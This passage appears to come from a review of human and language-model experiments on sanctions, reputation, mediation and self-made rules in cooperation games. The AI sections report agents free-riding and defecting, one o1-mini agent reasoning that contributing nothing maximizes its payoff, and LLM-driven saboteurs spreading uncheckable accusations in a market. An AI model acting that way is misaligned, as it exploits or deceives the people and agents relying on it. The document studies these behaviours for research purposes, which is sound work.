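Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students punished free-riders to a fairly similar degree everywhere. But in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, and contributions were lower where they did this more (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge was probably part of the motive, since students who had been punished in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next.

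This antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and does not replace them. Their evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and countries with weak courts also differ in many other ways.

Groups in Melbourne and Athens played the game under identical rules. Based on these averages, removing punishment would reduce a group's contributions by about two thirds in Melbourne but would not reduce them in Athens.

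### What a sanction leaves behind

After punishment was removed, the partners in Fehr and Gächter's experiment ended up roughly where they would have been if they had never had it. In some other experiments, people ended up worse than that.

Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, developed a design they called "Removing The Sanction", in which some participants have a sanction that is then removed and others never have one. In three experiments, people who had experienced the sanction trusted their fellow group members less than people who had not experienced it did. The sanction also undermined cooperation when trust had initially been high. Their explanation is that people may contribute out of goodwill or fear while a fine is in force, so others can learn little from those contributions about what they will do once the fine is gone.

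The same worry affects people who still have the sanction, and it can lead a group to need an institution partly because it already has one. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about what their group could achieve. Those people strongly supported keeping the system, whatever feedback they received.

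Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) also found, in two experiments that combined rewards with punishments, that cooperation fell significantly after the sanctions ended. An appeal to people's morals had raised cooperation as much as the sanctions did, and its effect was more likely to last.

Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tried to reproduce the damage with punishment alone and could not. They put 200 students in Japan into groups of four for ten rounds. In one condition, anyone who gave less than 10 of their 20 points lost 12 points, and this rule ended without warning after five rounds. Before any fine, giving 10 points instead of nothing left a player only 5 points worse off, so the fine made giving 10 the better choice for a selfish player. Contributions averaged 14.1 points under the fine, compared with 8.5 in groups that never had one. The average under the fine was well above the required 10 points,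 perhaps because the fine reassured people who give when they expect others to. After the fine ended, the groups that had faced it averaged 7.7 points, compared with 5.7 in the groups that never had it.

The last difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from damage of about 0.1 standard deviations to a benefit of about 0.8, so serious damage looks unlikely in this setting and a lasting benefit is possible. Mizuno and Shimizu point out that their control groups were giving only 28 percent of their points by then, compared with about half in Chen and colleagues' experiment. There may have been little goodwill for the fine to destroy. That would fit Mulder and colleagues' finding that sanctions hurt cooperation where trust was high at the start.

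If distrust causes the damage, an authority might prevent it by expressing trust. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) tested this online with 2,823 Americans. Everyone played one round with a sanction and then at least one more, usually without it. Some participants read that the researchers had dropped the sanction because "We trust that most people invest sufficiently". Others read that the researchers did not trust people, or got no explanation. In the main experiments, those who read the trust message contributed about 25 percent more than those who got no explanation, whether the sanction had come from a central authority, an outside player or a groupmate.

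People gave as little when the sanction was removed without a message as when the message openly expressed distrust. In one experiment, groups that lost the sanction but read a message of trust gave about as much as groups that kept it for the second round. The messages didn't change anyone's material incentives, so their effect is good evidence that the drop in giving depends on what people expect from each other. But participants got no feedback until the end, so they never saw anyone free-ride after the sanction ended. The experiments by Posten and colleagues therefore don't show whether a message of trust would still work if people saw others free-riding.

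### Habits and prices

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether good conduct outlasts the institution that supports it. The institution was the prospect of meeting the same partner again, and there were no fines. They randomly assigned each session, with 96 people in total, to one of two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In both, mutual cooperation paid 4 and mutual cheating paid 1. In the first version, cheating a cooperator paid 5 and the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the second, cheating a cooperator paid 6 and the chance was 1/8.

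The condition for lasting cooperation given earlier requires a chance of at least 1/4 in the first version and 2/5 in the second, so cooperation was sustainable only in the first. People did mostly cooperate in the first version and mostly cheat in the second.

After about 50 rounds, everyone made a series of one-off anonymous decisions. When they could share 100 units with a person who had no say, people from the cooperative version gave away 22.7 percent and people from the other version gave 9.5 percent. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated this online with 237 people and with recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games. This time the two groups gave 27.4 and 16.5 percent, so the givers were not simply repaying the people they had played with. In another laboratory experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative version were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had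 been selfish towards a third person.

The carry-over was strong among people who gave at least one wrong answer on a short test of reflective thinking, but was not detectable among those who got everything right. This is consistent with a habit that people can override if they stop to think. The experiment had no neutral group, so the good rules may have made people behave better, the bad rules may have made them behave worse, or both. People also made the one-off decisions straight after the repeated games and without feedback, so the experiment did not test whether the habit lasts once they deal with someone who lacks it.

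A well-known case of a sanction increasing the behavior it penalized comes from day-care centers in Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late at ten centers over four weeks. Six centers then began to fine parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness at the six centers roughly doubled, and it did not fall when the fine was removed after 12 weeks.

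The fine may have weakened an internalized norm, because parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not require the norm to have changed. Parents had not known what the center might do about lateness. They learned from the fine that the consequence was small, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. The attendance records are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

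The studies conflict less than they first appear to. Contributions usually drop when an effective sanction ends, but whether researchers report damage depends on what they compare those contributions with. Mizuno and Shimizu's players gave about half as much after the fine as during it, but no less than people who had never had one. The effect also depends on the kind of institution. When people cooperate because they will meet again, others can mistake their conduct for decency and may come to see it as normal, whereas a fine makes people doubt the motive.

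Timing probably explains some of the rest. Peysakhovich and Rand measured single decisions within minutes of the repeated games, whereas Fehr and Gächter's players had ten rounds in which to watch each other stop cooperating. Even a real habit could vanish by the fifth round. None of the laboratory experiments ran for more than a couple of hours, so they provide little evidence about norms that took years to form.

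### When the police stop work

On September 19, 1944, the German occupation forces arrested the Danish police. An improvised, unarmed watch corps replaced them for the rest of the occupation and could do little unless it caught an offender in the act. *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (Andenaes, 1966) reports that Copenhagen had about ten robberies a year in 1939 and ten a month in 1943. After the arrests, robberies passed a hundred a month and kept rising. Thefts reported to insurance companies, a useful measure when there are no police to report to, soon increased at least tenfold.

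Fraud and embezzlement did not rise noticeably. Andenaes argued that this was because the culprit is usually obvious once such a crime is discovered, so victims depended less on detectives. The courts also imposed much harsher sentences on the few thieves who came before them, but this did not make up for the lower chance of being caught. Both observations are consistent with Becker's view that certainty of punishment matters more than severity.

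Some of the increase after the arrests might have happened anyway, since the country was under wartime occupation and short of goods, and robbery had already risen twelvefold before the arrests. But the jump followed the arrests closely and was concentrated in crimes where finding the culprit depends most on police. A general wartime decline in morals would not explain that pattern as easily.

Montreal's police went on strike for about 16 hours on October 7, 1969. Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (2002) gives the usual tally: six banks robbed, a hundred shops looted, 12 fires and three million dollars' worth of damage. Two people died, one of them a provincial police officer. The firefighters were also on strike, which made arson more destructive. Much of the violence began with a protest by taxi drivers against a limousine company's monopoly at the airport. Their grievance predated the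 police strike, which gave them an opportunity to act on it. A single day in one city cannot show how much of the disorder the police strike caused.

A more recent strike lasted long enough to affect killings. In February 2017, relatives of military police officers in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo blocked the gates of the barracks, because the officers could not legally strike. The police union counted more than a hundred killings in the first week, in a state that had averaged three or four a day. Buses stopped, shops and schools closed, and the federal government sent in soldiers. The closures and the soldiers should both have reduced crime, which makes the rise more striking. However, the union was in a pay dispute and so was not a neutral source, and its figure is a raw count rather than a statistical estimate.

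Studies with better statistics have found less dramatic effects. Erdwin Pfuhl's *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (1983) compared reported burglary, robbery, larceny and car theft before, during and after police strikes in 11 American cities and found no significant or systematic effect. Supervisors and officers from other forces often fill in during strikes, so residents may have seen little change in the chance of arrest. People may also report fewer crimes when they don't expect the police to respond.

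In *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime* (2017), Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe studied a police slowdown in New York in late 2014 and early 2015. Officers sharply cut summonses and arrests for minor offenses but still responded to serious crimes. Complaints of major crimes such as burglary and felony assault fell during the slowdown and shortly afterwards. New York lost only part of its enforcement, perhaps a part that had irritated more people than it deterred, whereas Copenhagen lost nearly all of it. The contrast suggests that a partial withdrawal may do no harm as long as offenders still expect police to respond to serious crimes.

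### What the human results predict for agents

A language model has probably read about many of these experiments in its training text. If it recognizes the public goods game, it may repeat the published result without having any of the motives that produced it. Tests on agents are more convincing when the setting disguises the game. With that caution, the human evidence implies several things that researchers can check:

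- Agents that lose a working punishment system should break more rules in the very next round, and violations should then keep rising for several rounds as the cooperators give up. A single jump with no further rise would mean that the agents respond to the penalty and pay little attention to each other.
- After ten or so rounds, they should behave about as well as agents that never had punishment. Clearly worse conduct would point to lost trust, and clearly better conduct to a norm that survived.
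- A notice that punishment has ended because the operators trust the agents should soften the drop, at least until the agents see someone cheat.
- Offenses by unidentified culprits should rise most. If every victim learns who did it and can refuse to deal with that agent again, the end of policing should matter less.
- The effect should differ between models. If some models punish cooperators, as students did in several cities, taking away their power to punish should leave the group no worse off.
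- A fine much smaller than the gain from an offense may increase offenses, and ending the fine should not undo the increase as long as the agents remember it.
- Clearing the agents' memories should erase both habits and distrust. Good conduct that survives the clearing must come from the model, its prompt or its present surroundings. No experimenter can run this test on people.

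## Cooperation games with AI agents: sanctions, reputation and no institution

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues released GovSim, the first common-pool resource game for language-model agents and the source of the fishery described earlier. Five agents running on the same model share a lake of fish, a pasture, or a river that their factories pollute, and nobody enforces any limits. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in all three settings, and the agents exhausted the resource in 43 of the 45 combinations. Even with the best model, the agents lasted to the end in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

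Some of this failure came from poor foresight. Agents did better when the prompt told them that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could sustain the resource with or without this hint, while small models failed without it. The hint adds no penalty and doesn't change what agents earn, so a model that overfishes only without it probably hasn't worked out the effects of its harvest, a problem that enforcement is poorly suited to fix.

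Newer models have had mixed results in a harder fishery. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did not tell agents how harvests affected later stocks or earnings, so the agents had to learn this from experience. When the fish grew back quickly, groups running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often survived to the 50-round limit, while groups running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually failed after about 30 rounds. When the fish grew back slowly, groups running smaller models collapsed early whatever instructions they started with. A run also counted as a failure if a single agent starved, and some groups that began with altruistic instructions failed because they fished too little.

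In GovSim, many models exhausted a shared resource when there was no enforcer. No version included an enforcer, so the results don't show whether one would have saved the resource. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents govern a GovSim commons under their own executable rules.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents a way to enforce contributions. In each of 15 rounds, every agent first joins a group with sanctions or one without, then uses its 20 tokens to play the public goods game within that group. Members of the group with sanctions then get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. One token buys either a reward of one token or a punishment that costs the target three.

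If all seven agents join the group with sanctions and contribute fully, each gets 32 tokens from the pot. A lone free-rider keeps its own 20 tokens and gets 27.4 from the pot, about 15.4 more in total than if it had contributed. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. But the agents can't talk, so they can't agree to punish free-riders. The software also gives every agent a new label each round, so none can become known as a free-rider.

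| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
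| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The first four models answer without reasoning at length first, and they never free-rode. The other five rows are reasoning models, which failed in different ways. Agents on o1-mini gradually left the group with sanctions and ended up contributing nothing. Agents on o3-mini at low and medium reasoning kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning were each run once, and their contributions swung up and down.

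One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that it had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation" and that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Agents on that model chose this group 72 percent of the time, so they had usually chosen the lack of enforcement that they then gave as a reason to free-ride. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into types. Agents whose cooperation was rising appealed to the common good 63 percentage points more often than agents whose cooperation was falling. These explanations may not reveal what drove the agents' choices. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini held when the payoffs changed and when the prompt presented the game as a story.

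The table gives little evidence that punishment produced the cooperation. GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished anyone, and the most generous model, Llama, gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. People in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which this game copies, gave 1.66 punishments for each reward. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make the agents contribute, or they may have been willing to contribute anyway. Joining the group with sanctions didn't guarantee generosity. Agents on o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined it but contributed only 11 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini agents joined much less often and contributed 15.

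### A punishment stage that brought no gain

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, assigned punishment instead of letting agents choose it. (A level-k player reasons k steps ahead about what others will do.) The game was Herrmann and colleagues' version of the public goods game, and the players were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The chance to punish raises people's final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but it didn't raise contributions for any of the models.

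| Model size, in billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

One possible explanation is in the last column. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment, which gave agents a reason to contribute less. Students in some cities also punished high contributors, partly out of revenge, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models punished high contributors even in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The largest model mostly punished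 low contributors, as an effective enforcer would, but still gained nothing.

The agents also had less to gain from punishment than people do. Without punishment, human contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, while Qwen's stayed level or rose slightly. Most of the benefit of punishment for people comes from stopping that fall. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 15.6 tokens out of 20, so punishment could have added at most 4.4. The 32-billion-parameter model could have contributed 12 more tokens, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its result.

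Wording mattered more than Teo's conclusion suggests. Teo tried four names for the same penalty, found that harsher words didn't consistently lower contributions, and attributed the losses to the cost of the penalty itself. But changing only the name from "points" to "punishment" raised the 14 billion model's final contribution from 5.9 tokens to 10.7. With "fee", the 7 billion model gave 16.0 tokens, slightly more than it gave with no punishment at all. The figures in the table come from the "deduction" wording, so the small losses there may reflect the prompt as much as the punishment. No wording produced anything close to the human gain. The sanctions were also weaker than agents had tried to impose, because the software recorded zero punishment when it couldn't read an agent's answer.

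The results of Teo and of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they look. The studies tested different models, and Guzman Piedrahita's agents could also reward each other. More importantly, those agents chose their own groups, so their high contributions are not evidence that sanctions made them contribute more.

Punishment does work in some other games. A review of this research by Hyland-Wood and colleagues describes a donor game in which costly punishment helped one model's agents keep cooperating over successive generations. It also describes *Law in Silico*, a simulated legal society in which agents committed fewer crimes when they believed penalties were harsher. That simulation tested single decisions, so no agent lived among others who had learned what the penalty was really like.

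### Reputation and the choice of partners

Reputation has produced some of the largest effects in this literature. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) put 20 GPT-4o mini agents into three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving program, and an investment game in which an agent could break its promise to share the proceeds. They instructed some agents to care about the group and others to care about themselves.

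After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and a similar note about its own standing. It may then gossip about the partner, and it decides whether to keep them as a contact for later rounds. Ren and colleagues removed parts of this system in separate runs and measured cooperation over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
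|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputation records | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little to the written records. In the energy game, about 90 percent of it was praise, so it would seldom have warned anyone about a cheat. In the runs with the full system, agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones. The merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model act similarly when they refuse to trade honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment.

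The experiment doesn't establish that fear of exclusion made the agents cooperate. The system also makes each agent write about how others see it after every meeting, and a model may behave better after writing such a note even if nobody else reads it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could let agents write the notes but hide them from everyone and fix the partners in advance.

### A norm the group votes for

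Gupta and colleagues tested a looser arrangement in their fishery. In each round, the agents proposed norms in plain language, voted for one, and saw the winning norm in their next prompt. The software didn't check whether anyone obeyed it, though agents could pay to punish each other. They could also see how well some other agents were doing and copy them. In further runs on three models, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents, or both.

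Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from others lasted 17.6, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. Voting alone worked best for agents that started with selfish instructions. Their groups lasted 38.2 rounds, sometimes longer than groups that could do both. In a fishery, an agent that copies the highest earner may well be copying the worst overfisher.

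The benefit of voting depended heavily on the model. With only the vote, groups on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds and groups on the other two models averaged 32.3. The agreed norm may help because it defines overfishing for everyone, which is the role Hadfield and Weingast give to law. It may also work as a reminder, much like the hint about next month's stock in GovSim. An experimenter could check this by showing the agents the wording of the norm without holding a vote.

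### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements using the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower bidder earns a bonus. Every prompt told the agent to maximize its own points.

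With no arrangement in place, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, including those that didn't reason first. This complicates the claim that reasoning undermines cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that newer models may all have been trained on text produced by reasoning models. The instructions probably matter too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, whereas an agent told to maximize its own points is following instructions when it free-rides.

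Under repetition, two players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player got a new partner every round and could see that partner's recent record. In one version, players could also see the records of their partner's past partners.

Mediation and contracts are easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A mediator could offer to play for anyone who asks, and announce that it will cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. If one player uses the mediator, the other gets 2 by using it too, but only 1 by staying out and defecting, because the mediator then defects as well. Whatever the partner does, using the mediator gives a player at least as much as staying out.

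A contract changes the payoffs directly. If a defector must transfer 2 to the other player, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use.

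| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Without an institution, this switching drives out the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that cooperate badly, because they earn less. The rules a population of agents operates under could therefore make the population better or worse behaved over time, even if no single model changes.

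Tewolde and colleagues proved that each arrangement can support full cooperation among rational players, provided that players in the repeated games are likely enough to meet again or keep playing. Universal defection also remains possible under every arrangement, so the theory can't explain why contracts did so much better than reputation. In the reputation games, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which is close to the opposite of what would make reputation work. Raising the chance of another round should also give agents more reason to protect their reputations, but cooperation in these games fell slightly. The agents were apparently not weighing future payoffs as the theory of repeated games assumes.

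Ren and colleagues got cooperation of 85 percent or more from reputation in all three games, but in Tewolde's study reputation recovered less than a third of the possible gain. An important difference is that Ren's agents could drop a partner with a bad record, while Tewolde's software assigned partners at random. Tewolde's agents could punish a cheat only by defecting against it, which put a defection on their own record. Some of Ren's agents also had instructions to care about the group.

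### A market with a mediator, sanctions and a court

Ng and Shen (2026) move the comparison to a market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods. An agent loses 1 point of utility for each unit it produces and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. Agents barter with seven to nine neighbors. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen tell each agent in its prompt that it has no loyalty to the others and should maximize its own utility.

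The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight arrangements. Ng and Shen added four programmed cheats at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151, by which time nearly half of the traders were cheats. They then added up the honest agents' average utility from each round.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats arrived | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees delivery | 359 | 1,556 |
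| Public reputation scores and free choice of neighbors | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends automatically | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

The mediator charges nothing and needs one action from each side. If both use it, neither can cheat. Agents sent 58 percent of their trades through it, and none of the remaining trades ended in cheating. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

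The market with messages alone lost only about a tenth of its early utility after 16 cheats had joined. It had no formal institution, but every agent saw a summary of its past dealings with each partner and could warn the others publicly. Repeated dealing seems to have served much of the purpose of an institution, as the theory would predict for neighbors who keep meeting.

The poor results for the court and the sanctions are harder to explain. Ng and Shen argue that each agent left the punishing to others, and that fees put victims off going to court. A complaint cost 1 to file and brought the victim 3 if it succeeded, while a failed one cost a further 2. A victim who wins with probability p can therefore expect

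3p − 1 − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 3

which is positive when p is above 60 percent. The court checked complaints against a public ledger, so a genuine victim should nearly always have won. And if agents had simply ignored the court and the sanctions, those markets should have done about as well as the one with messages alone. They did far worse even in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. Perhaps agents used the sanctions destructively, or the longer instructions distracted them from trading.

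Chance could also explain the result, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. They also attacked the mediated market with cheats that ran on a language model and spread rumors. The most effective version attached uncheckable accusations to real trades and cut the honest agents' utility by 13 percent. An earlier, cruder version raised their utility by 14 percent, which Ng and Shen suggest happened because the saboteurs added useful trade. If an attack can help its victims that much, the 15 percent gap between the mediator and the runner-up is weak evidence that the mediator is better. The gap between the mediator and costly sanctions is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

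Contracts ranked first in CoopEval but did worse than messages alone in the market. In CoopEval, a contract covered one simple decision, and payments followed automatically once everyone had accepted it. In the market, each contract needed a proposal and a signature, and agents broke 21 percent of those that came due. Agents made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. The results for reputation are more consistent across the studies. Public scores alone didn't help the market, but scores combined with the freedom to drop a neighbor apparently did. This fits the contrast between Ren's results and Tewolde's.

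### Whether a more capable model can replace an institution

If misbehavior or failure comes from poor reasoning, a better model might make the institution unnecessary. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compared institutions with better models, mostly on tasks where a group has to pool information. In one task, 16 cards each rule out some of 12 possible answers, and no worker sees enough cards to solve the puzzle. Han's institution gave four workers four cards each, checked their notes against the cards, and merged the notes into one table. With this help, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70 billion model that made the same number of calls without it, because the larger model could not deduce clues it never received.

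The advantage disappeared when a strong model could do the institution's work itself. Han tested newer models on three tasks: finding the latest version of a record, deciding which expert to trust, and dealing with reporters who had a motive to lie. Each test measured how much more a valid rule helped than a deliberately broken one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was zero on all three tasks because it could work out the answer from the raw records. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed the rule for some of the work, and DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a great deal. With only ten pairs of runs per task and model, the tests could have missed small benefits.

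Han also simulated groups in which some programmed reporters had an incentive to lie. Auditing a tenth of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27 to 54 percent, 13.5 points higher than when reporters got more accurate information but no audits. When audits could not tell false reports from true ones, sanctions brought no improvement, however severe they were. This is consistent with Becker's formula, in which a penalty deters nobody if the chance of conviction is zero.

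Han then replaced the reporters with language models, which never lied in 2,400 decisions. The experiment therefore could not show whether audits deter language models from lying. It suggests that the dispositions of the two model families, Llama and Mistral, were enough to keep them honest in this setting.

In CoopEval's social dilemmas, the newest models defected more than GPT-4o did when they had no institution to rely on, but they also made better use of institutions when they had them. With a mediator, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned over 85 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, while GPT-4o earned 24 percent, partly because it often failed to delegate. If that pattern holds for later models, institutions will matter more as agents improve, and agents will lose more when one fails.

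### Never having an institution and losing one

Most of these experiments can't test the effect of losing an institution, because they compare agents that have one with agents that never did. GovSim's fishers never had an enforcer. Teo and Ren and colleagues ran their conditions separately, and Tewolde and colleagues started each game afresh. Ng and Shen attacked a mediator, but it kept working throughout. The o1-mini agents that gradually left the group with sanctions came closer to losing an institution, but they chose to leave and could rejoin in any round.

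Gupta and colleagues withdrew punishment at step 15 of a run, in a test of ten programmed agents that used no language model. Cooperation then faded, and the fish stock ran down faster than in runs where punishment continued. The program made agents copy those who earned more, and overfishers earned more once nobody punished them, so the decline followed from the simulation's rules. The test was a check that the simulation behaves as human groups do, and it doesn't show what a language model would do.

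Short memories would also make the loss of an institution hard to study in some of these games. Guzman Piedrahita's agents saw only their own last five rounds, so six rounds after sanctions were withdrawn, an agent's own history would not show that it had ever been subject to them. Any lasting effect would have to come through the other agents' behavior, for example if one agent stopped contributing in the first five rounds after the withdrawal and the rest followed.

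A proper test would repeat Fehr and Gächter's design with language-model agents that keep their full history. Some groups would lose a working mediator or punishment system halfway through, and others would never have one. CoopEval gives some reason to expect both kinds of group to end up behaving alike. Its agents mostly justified cooperation by their own payoffs under the current rules, and an agent that reasons this way should defect as soon as the mediator or punishment system is removed, whatever it did before.

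## Experiments in which AI agents vote on their own rules

In most of the games described so far, the experimenters chose the institution or at least its form. When agents write their own rules, they can also fail by proposing the rule they need and then voting it down.

Several earlier simulations included only part of this process. In *Project Sid* (2024), agents voted on amendments to a constitution's tax rules, but the simulation had no police. *Law in Silico* (2025) had courts and enforcement, but a separate module wrote the laws. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), personas such as an idealist and a libertarian drafted 40 constitutions and voted on every clause, but they only debated the rules and never had to live under them.

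Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes a game called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. The software carries out the laws that pass.

### One round of lawmaking

Five agents running on the same model share a simulated fishery designed by Piatti and colleagues for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round. An agent that catches fewer makes up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

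Each round begins with the harvest, when every agent chooses how many fish to take. The agents then discuss what rules they need, and each may propose one law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set the penalty for exceeding a limit, move fish between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game. It can't create fish or set a catch limit that would starve an agent.

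The software next runs each proposal on a copy of the game. If the proposal breaks one of these restrictions, its author sees the error and has two chances to fix it. If it passes the test, every agent gets a ballot with a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". Voters don't see the code. A majority vote makes the law binding, a step called ratification. The software then runs the law every round until the agents repeal it.

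Unlike in Emergence World, enforcement is certain here. By default, the software takes back everything an agent catches above its limit, so the probability of punishment in Becker's formula is 1. A law can fail to help only if the agents reject it, pass it too late or write it badly. The agents passed one law to give fish to poor agents, but it didn't deduct the fish from the treasury, so the software cancelled the payment whenever it came due.

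### Three levels of scarcity

Because the remaining fish double after each harvest, agents can take half of a full lake every round. Rehm varied the lake's capacity:

- Under abundance it stays at 100. The lake yields 50 fish a round, and the five agents need 35.
- Under strain it falls to 65, which yields 32.5. The surplus from the early rounds just covers the gap if the agents save it.
- Under fatal scarcity it falls to 56, which yields 28, exactly enough for four agents.

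If five agents take 35 fish from a full lake of 56, the remaining 21 grow to 42. Taking another 35 leaves 7, which grow to 14, enough for only two agents. The lake collapses even though nobody takes more than they need to live. Four agents would take 28, and the lake would refill to 56 every time.

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs per model in each condition. The main measure was whether the group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Exile doesn't count as starvation, so a group that expels four members and keeps one alive counts as a success.

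| | Survival without starvation, no lawmaking | Survival without starvation, with lawmaking | Average survivors, no lawmaking | Average survivors, with lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% | 3.12 | 3.98 |
| Strain | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Under abundance, only the lawmaking group succeeded in 12 matched pairs of runs, and only the other group succeeded in 3 (p = 0.035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and the gain is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.21). The effect also differed between models. With lawmaking, groups on Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while groups on Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

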